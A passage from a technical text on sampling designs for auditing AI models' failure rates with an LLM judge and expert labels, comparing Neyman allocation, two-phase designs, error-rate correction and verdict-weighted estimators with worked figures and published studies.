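The last column follows from the usual sample-size calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, the gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors wide. For the Neyman design, that means

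total labels = 2.80² × (0.0834 + 0.0703)² / 0.01², or about 1,850.

For random labels without the verdicts, the calculation uses the sum of the two models' variances, 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99, instead of the squared sum, and gives about 2,315 labels per model. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap of half a percentage point would take about four times as many labels if the variances stayed the same.

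The calculation assumes that the labelled outputs are a small part of each group, but 1,850 labels would cover more than half of the flagged outputs. If the evaluator cares only about these particular 10,000 outputs per model, that coverage reduces the uncertainty, and the number of labels needed falls to about 1,580 with Neyman allocation and 3,760 when labelling outputs at random. If the outputs represent everything the models might produce, random variation in which outputs they produced adds a little uncertainty instead. Neyman allocation then needs about 1,970 labels, and labelling at random still needs 4,630.

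The choice of final test also matters when failures are this rare. *Comparison of disease prevalence in two populations in the presence of misclassification* (Tang, Qiu and Poon, 2012) compares tests for this kind of data, where a fallible classifier has labelled everyone in both groups and an accurate one has checked some of them. The paper recommends the score test, which calculates the standard error assuming that the two rates differ by exactly the amount being tested. Its rate of false findings stayed close to the intended level, and the sample-size formula based on it was fairly accurate.

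### How many expert reviews a judge can replace

The middle row of the table shows that if the experts read random outputs, using a judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by only about a quarter, even though the judge agrees with the experts on 96.7% of A's outputs and 98.6% of B's.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, explains the result. Kim starts from the number of expert reviews that a study would need without a judge and asks how many it needs if a judge has also rated a larger set of outputs. The answer depends on R², the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts'. Solving Kim's variance equation gives

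reviews needed = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n − R²),

where n is the number of reviews needed without a judge and N is the number of outputs that the judge rates. With R² at 0.7 and 2,000 outputs judged, 65 reviews can do the work of 200. As N grows, the number of reviews falls towards n × (1 − R²) and no further, however many verdicts the evaluator buys.

In the audit, R² is only 0.27 for Model A and 0.22 for Model B, so with random labels the judge can save at most 27% and 22% of the reviews. Agreement is high because nearly all outputs are acceptable and the judge passes most of them, but R² is low because 294 of the 454 outputs that the judge flags for Model A are acceptable. The judge's specificity on Model A would have to rise from 0.97 to 0.998, with the same sensitivity, for R² to reach 0.7. When failures are rare, high agreement is therefore a poor guide to how many expert reviews a judge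 can replace. Kim also points out that a judge with a modest R² still saves some reviews, so an evaluator need not reject it for missing an agreement threshold.

The statistical idea goes back to 1970, when Aaron Tenenbein proposed a double-sampling scheme that combines a cheap measuring device, which misclassifies some items, with an expensive one that makes no errors. The cheap device classifies a large sample, and the expensive one classifies a random part of it. Tenenbein derived the two sample sizes that give the most precision for a fixed cost and compared the scheme with spending the whole budget on accurate measurements.

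Sampling flagged outputs at a higher rate than unflagged ones saves much more. In the audit, it reduces the total from 3,460 labels to 1,850, or by 46%. Kim also considers unequal sampling but finds a saving of at most 12.9%, because the groups are different. Kim divides the outputs by type, for instance by which aspect of a conversation the experts rate, and assumes that the experts' ratings vary equally in every group while only the judge's R² differs. The audit groups outputs by verdict, and in both models the variance of a label is more than 50 times as large among flagged outputs as among unflagged ones.

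Neyman allocation can improve only slightly on proportional allocation when outputs are grouped in other ways. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 labels. The typical error was 2.46 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size and 2.41 points under Neyman allocation. Equal numbers per group gave an error of 4.56 points, because many labels went to groups with few answers. The two better rules placed labels similarly because GPT-5.5 got about a fifth of the questions wrong and a few large groups held most of the answers.

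### When the experts find no missed failures

The audit may miss every failure among a model's unflagged outputs. Each model has 40 such failures, and the experts read about one in 30 of its unflagged outputs. Each failure therefore has about a 29 in 30 chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that the sample misses all 40 is roughly (29/30)⁴⁰, or 26%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the two models is about 45%.

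Suppose experts find 15 failures among Model B's 40 labelled flagged outputs, about as many as expected, and none among its 326 labelled unflagged ones. The verdict-weighted estimate is 0.60%. Because every label in the unflagged group was the same, the usual formula estimates that group's variance as zero, and the interval reflects only the uncertainty from the flagged outputs. The 95% interval runs from 0.36% to 0.83% and excludes the true rate of 1%. Over many repetitions of the audit, B's interval would contain the true rate only about three-quarters of the time, and when it missed, it would almost always be too low.

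The interval for the difference is less affected in this audit. If neither sample contains a missed failure, both failure rates are estimated 0.4 points too low and the errors cancel. But this again depends on the judge having missed the same number of failures on both models, which the evaluator cannot know beforehand.

Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for the relevant ones and must estimate how many the search missed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies confidence intervals for recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, which corresponds to a judge's sensitivity. If a sample of the unretrieved documents contains nothing relevant, the usual method gives perfect recall with an interval of zero width. Webber notes that this creates a perverse incentive, because the makers of a search tool can make its recall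 look better by checking fewer documents. The method can also produce impossible values, such as an upper limit of 107% on recall for one team in a 2009 evaluation of legal searches.

Webber tested replacements in simulated searches where relevant documents were rare. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true recall.

| Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Usual normal approximation | 86% |
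| Normal, after adding 1 to every count | 90% |
| Normal, after adding 2 to every count | 83% |
| Simulation from beta-binomial distributions | 95% |

Adding a small number to every count, a popular fix, does not work reliably here. When misses are very rare, even two imaginary misses can exceed the number expected in the sample, and the method then overstates how many the search missed.

The simulation method that Webber recommends is easy to adapt to a failure rate. For Model B, the evaluator draws a plausible missed-failure share from a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 326.5, which are the counts of failures and acceptable outputs in the sample plus one half each. A second draw, with parameters 15.5 and 25.5, gives a plausible precision. The evaluator combines the two into a failure rate and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval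 for B of about 0.4% to 1.4%, which includes the true rate. Webber's full version draws whole numbers of failures among the unlabelled documents, which matters when the sample covers much of a group.

By exact calculation, if 1.1% of unflagged outputs were failures, a sample of 326 of them would contain no failures 2.5% of the time. A sample with no failures is therefore compatible with up to about 110 missed failures in Model B, more than its actual total number of failures.

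### Planning with guesses

Neyman allocation requires the evaluator to know each group's failure rate, which the expert labels are meant to estimate. A small pilot can provide rough values. Neyman warned that adjusting the sample sizes wrongly can give a larger variance than sampling each group in proportion to its size, and he recommended proportional sampling when the researcher has no prior information.

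In the audit, the warning applies only to extreme mistakes. The variance stays within about 10% of its minimum if between 15% and 40% of A's labels go to flagged outputs. Suppose the evaluator plans for 5 missed failures when there are 40. The formula then puts half of A's labels on flagged outputs, and the standard error of A's failure rate is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.40 if the evaluator had planned for the correct number and 0.57 under proportional sampling. Neyman allocation does worse than proportional sampling only if more than about 72% of the labels go to flagged outputs, which would require the evaluator to plan for less than one missed failure.

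*Optimizing a mixed allocation* studies compromises between proportional sampling and Neyman allocation and proves that precision changes little near the best allocation. A compromise halfway between the two would put about 15% of A's labels and 6% of B's on flagged outputs. If the planning values were right, its variance would be about 9% higher for A and 4% higher for B than under Neyman allocation. It would also put more labels on unflagged outputs, in case the judge is less accurate than planned.

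Setting a minimum number of unflagged labels gives more direct protection. If experts find no failures among m unflagged outputs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the missed-failure share is below about 3/m. Ruling out a share of 1% or more therefore takes at least 300 unflagged labels per model, and ruling out 0.5% takes 600. The 800-label audit just meets the 1% standard. A 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure in each model requires about 700 unflagged labels per model, or 1,400 in total, which exceeds the whole budget. With a budget of 1,850 labels, Neyman allocation provides nearly 750 unflagged labels per model, and the chance of finding no missed failures falls to about 4% for each model.

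If the judge also gives a confidence score, the evaluator can save labels by dividing the unflagged outputs further by that score. Suppose the judge came close to flagging 1,000 of A's unflagged outputs, and these contain 30 of the 40 missed failures. With three groups instead of two, Neyman allocation puts about a quarter of A's labels on these borderline outputs. The variance falls by a third, and the chance of finding no missed failure in 434 labels falls from one in four to about one in 40. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses groups of this kind in a different estimator, which restricts the judge's error rates to ranges calculated from the labels. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The estimator's mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest competing method, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

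When the evaluator uses only a two-way verdict, the standard methods of correcting for unequal sampling all give the verdict-weighted estimate. They can differ once the evaluator adds information such as confidence or topic. Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, compared several of these methods. They preferred one that combines a prediction for every person with a correction based on those who had the full diagnosis, because it was more robust than the alternatives and about as precise.

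### When screening first is worth it

Epidemiologists call this design a two-phase survey. Everyone takes a cheap screening test, and some then have a full diagnostic assessment. The results in medicine are less encouraging than those of the audit. Newman, Shrout and Bland (1990) found in *The efficiency of two-phase designs in prevalence surveys of mental disorders* that two phases can make an estimate more efficient, but the gain is sometimes too modest to justify the extra complexity. They illustrated this with data on 3,258 residents of Edmonton. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) likewise concludes that efficiency alone does not necessarily justify the design. *The 10/66 dementia research group* gives the rule of thumb that a single phase is more efficient when the screening test's sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1.6.

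By that rule, Model B should not have a two-phase audit, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity on it add up to 1.59. Yet the verdicts halve the number of labels needed to estimate B's failure rate, and the difference is due to the price of the first phase. In 1989 Shrout and Newman showed that, for a given disorder and screening test, the value of two phases depends on the cost of screening relative to diagnosis. The same holds in the audit if the evaluator can choose how many outputs to generate and judge. Two phases are then better if a verdict costs less than about 35% of an expert label for Model A, or about 21% for Model B. A screening interview by trained staff might well cost more than that, but a language model's verdict usually costs a tiny fraction of what a specialist's time does.

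Shrout and Newman's design also required a full assessment for everyone who screened positive. The same rule is a poor choice for an AI audit with 800 labels, even though a company that wants to fix its model's failures has reason to read every flagged output. Reading all 613 flagged outputs leaves 187 labels for more than 19,000 unflagged ones, and the standard error of the difference rises to 0.90 points, higher than if experts labeled outputs chosen at random and no judge were used. With 1,850 labels, the rule barely raises the standard error.

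*Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* addresses the conflict between estimating a rate and finding cases by assigning different notional costs to investigating cases and non-cases. Setting a lower notional cost for cases shifts the sample towards people who are likely to have the disease. One version of the method found about as many cases as Shrout and Newman's scheme, apparently with greater efficiency. The other found the most cases but had the largest standard errors.

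### A different target needs a different split

All the splits so far are meant for estimating failure rates. An evaluator measuring the judge's accuracy on each model should divide the labels very differently.

| Quantity to estimate | Best share of A's labels on flagged outputs | Best share of B's labels on flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 8% | 8% |
| Failure rate | 26% | 11% |
| Specificity | 92% | 92% |

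Sensitivity depends on how many failures the judge caught and how many it missed, and the number missed is by far the harder to estimate. To estimate sensitivity, almost all the labels should therefore go to unflagged outputs. Specificity depends on how many acceptable outputs the judge flagged, so estimating it requires labels on flagged outputs.

McNamee (2002), in *Optimal designs of two‐stage studies for estimation of sensitivity*, found the same contrast in medical tests. When the disease is rare, sampling in proportion to group size is usually close to the best design for estimating sensitivity but inefficient for specificity. For Model A, proportional sampling gives a variance about 3% above the minimum for estimated sensitivity, but nearly 19 times the minimum for estimated specificity. Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues, in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening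 tests*, looked for a design that serves both purposes and found that the savings come from checking fewer of the many people who test negative. To estimate recall, Webber advised putting about 80% of the labels on unretrieved documents, which was nearly optimal across a range of searches but left precision poorly estimated.

The audit's 800 labels, allocated to compare failure rates, are therefore good at detecting a difference in the judge's specificity between the models but poor at detecting a difference in its sensitivity. Specificity differs by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.24 points, so the audit would almost certainly detect that difference. Sensitivity differs by 20 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 26 points.

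## Calibrating the judge or labelling each model directly

An evaluator with expert labels on a model's own outputs can count the failures among them, or use the labels to calibrate the judge by measuring its sensitivity and specificity for the error-rate correction. Lee and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both compared how many labels the two approaches need, and counting needed fewer in most of the cases they examined. This finding applies only to the error-rate correction, with which most judges would not save expert time. Another formula uses the same labels more efficiently.

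### An interval for the corrected failure rate

A corrected failure rate can be wrong because of chance in the flag rate, in the measured sensitivity or in the measured specificity. Lee and colleagues combine the three in an interval that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published in 2014 for disease prevalence. Its half-width at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(A + B + C) / J, where

A = flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / number of verdicts,

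B = failure rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / labelled failures,

C = (1 − failure rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / labelled acceptable outputs.

More verdicts shrink A, but only more expert labels shrink B and C. To make the interval reliable in small samples, the method adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each class of labelled outputs, and about two of each to the verdicts. It also shifts the interval's centre slightly and cuts off any part below 0% or above 100%.

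Lee and colleagues tested the interval on a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. The judge assessed 1,000 outputs, and experts labelled 100 failures and 100 acceptable outputs. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 failure rates, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An interval around the raw flag rate almost never did, except at a few failure rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

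The interval is reliable but wide. At a failure rate of 50%, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way. If the experts had labelled 200 random outputs without a judge, it would have been about 7 points.

### Choosing how many failures to label

The evaluator can narrow the interval by changing how many of the labels go to true failures. B + C is smallest when

labelled failures : labelled acceptable outputs = failure rate × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)) : (1 − failure rate) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity)).

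This is Neyman allocation again, with the true classes as the groups. Lee and colleagues use a simpler version for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to one. It replaces the failure rate with the flag rate, which the evaluator already knows, and the square roots with √(1 − sensitivity) and √(1 − specificity). Experts first label a pilot of about 10 failures and 10 acceptable outputs to estimate sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator then uses the rule to allocate the remaining labels.

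In the simulations, this split gave shorter intervals than equal numbers of failures and acceptable outputs, but an equal split is a weak baseline. At a failure rate of 10%, the simplified rule would choose about 50 failures and 150 acceptable outputs for the simulated judge, and the error from calibration would be 16% smaller than with 100 of each. A random sample of 200 outputs, with about 20 failures, gives a slightly smaller error than the rule's split, and experts don't have to search for extra failures.

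When failures are rare, the practical obstacle is finding enough of them. Model A failed 2% of the time in the audit, so experts would have to read about 500 random outputs to find the 10 failures for the pilot. That is more than the 434 labels the audit gave Model A, and the evaluator could estimate the failure rate from those 500 labels alone, with a standard error of 0.63 percentage points. The pilot would also measure specificity poorly. The judge wrongly flags 3% of Model A's acceptable outputs, so a sample of 10 acceptable outputs would contain no false flags about three-quarters of the time.

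For this model, the ideal split is 4.6% failures, or 18 in a sample of 400. A random sample contains about 8, and using the ideal split instead would reduce the variance by only 3%. The split matters much more for a judge that almost never flags an acceptable output. If specificity were 0.999 instead of 0.97, the best sample of 400 would contain 82 failures and have less than half the variance of a random one. But experts would have to read about 4,100 outputs to find that many.

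### Seven judges on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues then tried the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the votes as labels to estimate the win rates of six older models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits, and their average width ranged from 18 to 27 percentage points.

To find out whether the judge had saved any labels, they compared the variance of the correction with that of the same number of human labels alone, assuming unlimited verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.854 for the correction to have the smaller variance at even one failure rate. If both are 0.90, it has the smaller variance for failure rates between 17% and 83%. At a failure rate of 2%, both must be at least 0.981 for it to do so.

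Lee and colleagues placed seven judges on this map, using comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None fell in the region where the correction performs better, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On a different benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini fell in that region when estimating GPT-4's win rate. They conclude that whether the correction performs better depends on the task as well as the judge.

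They also checked how often each method put all six Arena models in the correct order.

| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Correct order, raw verdicts | Correct order, error-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Correcting the verdicts of the two weaker judges helped a great deal. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already gave the right order in most splits, and a correction based on few labels added enough noise to spoil that order nearly half the time. With four times as many labels, the corrected verdicts gave the right order more often than the raw ones, though the raw verdicts did worse in the last row partly because fewer votes remained to test them on. The comparison omits the order that the human labels alone would have given, so it does not show whether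 the judge helped.

### Fifty-six pairs of models and judges

Choi and colleagues express the same comparison as a single number. Their label-efficiency ratio is the number of random labels needed to estimate a failure rate directly, divided by the number needed to calibrate the judge for the same precision:

ratio = failure rate × (1 − failure rate) × J² / [failure rate × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)) + (1 − failure rate) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity))]².

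A ratio above one means calibration needs fewer labels. The formula favours calibration because it assumes unlimited verdicts, the best split of labels by true class, and no effort spent finding failures.

They had each of eight models judge the other seven's answers to up to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, which gave 56 pairs and 413,562 verdicts. Only 6 pairs had a ratio above one. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images, no pair had a ratio above one.

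When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, the ratio was only 0.25, which means that calibrating the judge would take four times as many labels as estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy directly. The ratio was this low even though 84% of the judge's verdicts were right. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been right almost as often as Claude Sonnet 5.

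Choi and colleagues also calculated how much a human label must cost before calibration saves money as well as labels. The threshold was about $0.09 for GPT-5.5 judging Llama, because the verdicts were cheap and the saving in labels was large. For the other five pairs it ranged from $0.34 to $21.55, and was highest for pairs whose ratio was barely above one. For the remaining 50 pairs, calibration would not save money at any label price.

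### Combining the two estimates

If experts label a random sample of the model's own outputs, the evaluator can use the same labels for both calibration and counting, which both studies treat as alternatives. The benefit of doing both depends on r² from Kim's formula, the squared correlation between verdicts and expert labels.

Verdicts vary from one output to the next for two reasons. The judge flags failures more often than acceptable outputs, and it is also inconsistent within each class. The total variance is therefore

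flag rate × (1 − flag rate) = J² × failure rate × (1 − failure rate) + inconsistency,

where the inconsistency is failure rate × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − failure rate) × specificity × (1 − specificity). The squared correlation r² is the share of the total that comes from the first term.

With m random labels and unlimited verdicts, the variance of the error-rate correction is the inconsistency divided by m × J². The inconsistency is (1 − r²) times the total variance of the verdicts, and J² is r² times that total, divided by failure rate × (1 − failure rate). Dividing one by the other gives

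variance of the correction = failure rate × (1 − failure rate) / m × (1 − r²) / r².

The part before the last multiplication sign is the variance of simply counting failures, so the correction has a lower variance than counting only if r² is above one half. This threshold is the boundary of the region that Lee and colleagues mapped.

The correction does worse than counting so often because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to count how many of the labelled outputs were failures. The error in counting comes from how many failures the sample happens to contain, while the error in the correction comes from how the judge happened to rate the outputs in each class. In large samples these errors are independent, so averaging the two estimates improves on both. The best average gives the count a weight of 1 − r² and the correction a weight of r², and its variance is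 (1 − r²) times that of counting.

This average is the verdict-weighted estimate. In the opening section, 200 labels on a model with a true failure rate of 10% gave an estimate of 13.0% by counting and 9.7% after the error-rate correction. In that sample r² was 0.51, so the average is 0.49 × 13.0 + 0.51 × 9.7 = 11.3%, the same as the result from the verdict-weighted formula.

| Estimate from the same 200 labels | Failure rate | 95% interval |
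|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | 13.0% | 8.3% to 17.7% |
| Error-rate correction, with Lee and colleagues' interval | 9.7% | 4.8% to 14.4% |
| Verdict-weighted | 11.3% | 8.3% to 14.3% |

The verdict-weighted interval is about a third narrower than the intervals from counting and from the correction. The correction's interval is slightly wider than the one from counting, so an evaluator who compared only those two would have concluded that the judge didn't help.

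In large samples, the verdict-weighted estimate never does worse than counting, because 1 − r² cannot exceed one. Chen and colleagues rank it joint first with PPI++ at the best λ and a maximum-likelihood fit to all the data. They rank plain prediction-powered inference next and, unless the judge is perfect, the error-rate correction last. By the formulas above, the correction's standard error is 1/r times that of the verdict-weighted estimate. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the correction's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

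Small samples weaken the guarantee because the evaluator must estimate the weights from the same few labels. They harm the correction even more because it divides by an estimated J. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated settings, 20 random labels contained only about three positive cases, and the typical error in the estimated sensitivity was 0.3.

### The most that a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when the items for experts to label are chosen at random, no unbiased method can reduce the variance by more than a factor of 1 / (1 − r²). They also proved that if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model succeeds, r² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. They had in mind new models, which may be better at a task than any available judge.

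The judge disagrees with the experts when it raises a false flag or misses a failure, and it either catches or misses each of the model's failures. Missed failures count in both totals, so if disagreements are at least as common as failures, false flags are at least as common as caught failures and precision is at most one half. Because r² equals J times the difference between precision and missed-failure share, it cannot exceed precision for any judge that does better than chance.

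If experts find that no more than half of a model's flagged outputs are real failures, the error-rate correction will not beat simply counting failures in a random sample of that model's outputs labelled by experts. Both models in the audit fall below this threshold, with precision of 35% and 38%.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU (exam questions) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbots' replies), the best possible saving was usually less than half of the labels. The exceptions occurred when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat, but it stayed below half for the strongest models.

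The limit applies only when experts label outputs at random. Choosing outputs by verdict and model saved more than half of the labels in the audit.

### A model that fails 2% of the time

For Model A in the audit, where the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, r² is 0.27. The table compares the estimators when 400 random labels and unlimited verdicts are available. The last row instead uses the best split of labels by true class and leaves out the effort of finding the failures.

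| Estimate | Variance compared with counting | Standard error | Labels needed to match 400 counted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-weighted, or PPI++ with the best λ | 0.73 | 0.60 points | 293 |
| Counting failures | 1 | 0.70 points | 400 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1.67 | 0.90 points | 668 |
| Error-rate correction | 2.73 | 1.16 points | 1,092 |
| Error-rate correction, best split by true class | 2.64 | 1.14 points | 1,056 |

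Depending on the formula, the same judge and labels can therefore cut the expert work by about a quarter or nearly triple it. A standard error of 1.16 points is too large to be of much use for estimating a failure rate of 2%.

About 90% of the correction's variance comes from specificity, even though sensitivity is poorly measured, with only about 8 failures in the sample. The judge's false-positive rate is 3%, estimated from 392 acceptable outputs with a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. Nearly all of A's outputs are acceptable, so most of that error passes into the estimated share of false flags, and dividing by J makes it larger. The evaluator is estimating a failure rate of 2% by subtracting an uncertain 3% from a flag rate of 4.5%.

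The result depends on the judged model as well as on the judge. The next table gives the number of random labels needed for a standard error of one point at different failure rates, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed.

| Failure rate | r² | Counting failures | Verdict-weighted | Error-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 99 | 83 | 513 |
| 2% | 0.27 | 196 | 143 | 535 |
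| 5% | 0.44 | 475 | 265 | 601 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 900 | 397 | 712 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 2,100 | 744 | 1,153 |

No single number of labels suits every model. With the verdict-weighted estimate, 400 labels would be more than enough for a model that fails 2% of the time and just enough for one that fails 10% of the time, but the correction would need more than 400 for every model in the table. The correction needs fewer labels than counting only when the failure rate is above about 7%. As failures become rarer, counting needs fewer labels for the same absolute precision, but the correction still needs about 500 because the evaluator must measure the false-positive rate accurately. The smallest numbers in the table are rough, since 83 labels from a model that fails 1% of the time would often contain no failures.

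### When the labels come from other outputs

Lee and colleagues defend the correction even though they know that other estimators have a smaller variance. Evaluators often collect expert labels once and reuse them for new batches of outputs with different failure rates. Of these estimators, only the correction remains valid in that case, as long as the judge's error rates stay fixed.

They demonstrated this with a simulation in which the outputs under study failed 50% of the time and the failure rate of the labelled outputs varied from 25% to 75%. The correction remained unbiased, while the other estimators became biased. When the labelled outputs fail only 25% of the time, the formulas give an estimated failure rate of 34% with the verdict-weighted estimate and 40% with plain prediction-powered inference.

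The bias can be just as serious when failures are rare. Suppose experts labelled outputs from an early version of the audit's Model A, which failed 10% of the time. The judge's precision on that version was 75% and its missed-failure share was 2.2%. Applying these figures to the current version's flag rate of 4.5% gives an estimated failure rate of 5.5%, while the correction gives the true rate of 2%.

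A judge whose error rates are already known is also much more useful than one that needs calibrating. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* gives a formula for the gain. With 400 labels and verdicts on another 9,600 outputs, knowing the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly would reduce the variance of A's estimated failure rate to 13% of the variance from counting failures in the labels alone. If the evaluator has to learn the error rates from the same 400 labels, the variance can fall to 74% at best.

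Calibrating the judge can therefore be worthwhile if the calibration is reused, even when it takes more labels than the alternative for a single model. At a 2% failure rate, calibrating the judge to a standard error of one percentage point takes 535 labels, while the verdict-weighted estimate takes 143 labels per model. Calibrating once needs fewer labels from the fourth model onwards, provided that the judge has the same error rates on every model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, for example if it reacts to the length or style of the outputs. If its specificity were one percentage point lower on a new model, the corrected failure rate would be about 1.3 points too high, which is more than the standard error that the 535 labels were meant to achieve.

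## Equal shares or two rounds of labels across many groups

To test whether a judge's error differs between models, experts have to label some outputs of every model, and a leaderboard can list a dozen or more. Each combination of a model and a verdict forms a cell. The evaluator can give every cell the same number of labels, or use a first round of labels to learn where the rest will be most useful. A recent benchmark of scientific reasoning used equal numbers. Statisticians working with HIV clinics, who face the same problem with patient records, have studied the two-round method.

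### Fifteen items from each of nine models

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* tests whether language models can find formulas that explain scientific data. A judge decides three of the scores. Validity is the share of a checklist of scientific requirements that a proposed formula meets. Structure is a five-level rating of how much of a hidden formula the model recovered. Memorisation records whether the model can write down a published formula without seeing any data.

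The benchmark's makers checked each score on 135 items, 15 from each of nine models. Within each model, they spread the items evenly over the judge's verdicts, using two levels for memorisation and four for the other scores. Five researchers with scientific training labelled every item without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name, and their majority vote became the expert label. Hiding the name matters because experts who expect more of a famous model might forgive its mistakes, and their bias would look like a difference in judge error.

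| Score | Exact agreement with experts | Kappa, judge and experts | Kappa, pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 89% | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Validity | 92% | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Structure | 67% | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The structure figure uses a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Only two of the 135 structure verdicts were more than one level away from the experts'. Overall, the judges disagreed with the experts about as much as the experts disagreed with each other.

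That is good evidence that the judges are usable, but it leaves their error rate on any single model almost unknown. Even if the judge and the experts agreed on all 15 of a model's items, the evaluator could only be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below 18%, because a rate of 18% would still produce perfect agreement 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵). For memorisation, only seven or eight of the 15 items have each verdict, and perfect agreement on seven items is compatible with an error rate of up to 35% for that verdict at the same confidence level.

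Comparing two models is harder still. If the judge is right on all 15 items from one model, an exact test will find a difference at the 5% level only if the judge is wrong on at least 5 of 15 items from another.

The published agreement figures pool all nine models, which could hide differences in judge error between them. The memorisation judge disagreed with the experts on 15 items. If five of these came from one model and ten from the other eight, the judge would be wrong a third of the time on the first model and 8% of the time on the rest, and overall agreement would still be 89%. Measuring an error rate of 11% to within 5 percentage points takes about 150 random items per model, which is more than the sample contained for all nine models combined.

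Validity is better measured because each formula has six or seven requirements to check. That makes 892 checks, or about 99 per model, enough to estimate a model's disagreement rate to within about 5 points if the checks were independent. Errors on the same formula probably occur together, so the real uncertainty is larger. GPT-6 leads GPT-5.5 by only 1.1 points on validity, and a difference in judge error too small for this sample to detect could reverse that order. GPT-6's 14.2-point lead on structure is much less likely to be reversed by judge error. The judge was one level off on about a third of the structure items, and a level is worth 25 points, so a model would gain only about 8 points even if all those errors raised its score.

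Sampling equal numbers of outputs for each verdict also changes the agreement figures. The benchmark's makers acknowledge that their figures describe their sample and not the raw outputs. In the audit of Models A and B, the judge's kappa on Model A would be 0.47 in a random sample and 0.35 in a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs.

Equal shares were reasonable for a general check across nine models. To test whether judge error differs between models, the makers could have used the same 135 labels on fewer models. With 45 items from each of three models, perfect agreement between the judge and the experts on one model's items would rule out a disagreement rate above about 6% for that model.

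### Five ways to sample clinic records

In *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*, Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues (2023) study databases of patient records that contain errors. Trained auditors can check a record against the patient's original chart, but checking every record is expensive. One HIV clinic in Nashville spends over $60,000 a year validating the records of about 4,000 patients.

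The researchers want to compare how often an outcome occurs in two groups of patients. The recorded outcome corresponds to the judge's verdict, the chart review to the expert label and the patient group to the AI model. Their methods also allow for errors in the recorded group. AI evaluators don't need this feature because they know which model produced each output. The table shows how the five designs the researchers compare would apply to an audit of two AI models.

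| Design | How it divides 400 labels |
|---|---|
| Simple random | 400 outputs drawn from both models together |
| Balanced by verdict | 200 flagged and 200 unflagged outputs, whichever model they come from |
| Balanced by group and verdict | 100 outputs from each of the four cells |
| Optimal | The split that gives the most precise comparison, if the evaluator knew the true failure and error rates |
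| Two-wave | 50 outputs from each cell, then 200 more where the first results suggest |

Lotspeich and colleagues measure the difference between the groups by the log odds ratio, which is the difference between the logarithms of the two groups' odds of failure (the failure rate divided by one minus the failure rate). They have no formula for the split that minimises its variance, so they search for it by computer. In their example, 400 audits can be split among four cells, with at least 10 in each, in 7.9 million ways. They first try 2,925 splits in steps of 15 records, then search around the best one in steps of 5, and finally in steps of 1. The best split in the first pass was 10, 115, 85 and 190 records. The last pass changed it only to 11, 114, 84 and 191, with almost no effect on the variance.

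An evaluator of AI models can skip the search by letting the judge's error rates differ freely between models. Neyman allocation then gives the split directly, with each cell's weighted spread divided by p(1 − p), where p is the model's failure rate. In the audit, this puts 37% of the labels on Model A, the same share as in the best split for the ratio of the failure rates.

### Where the simulated gains come from

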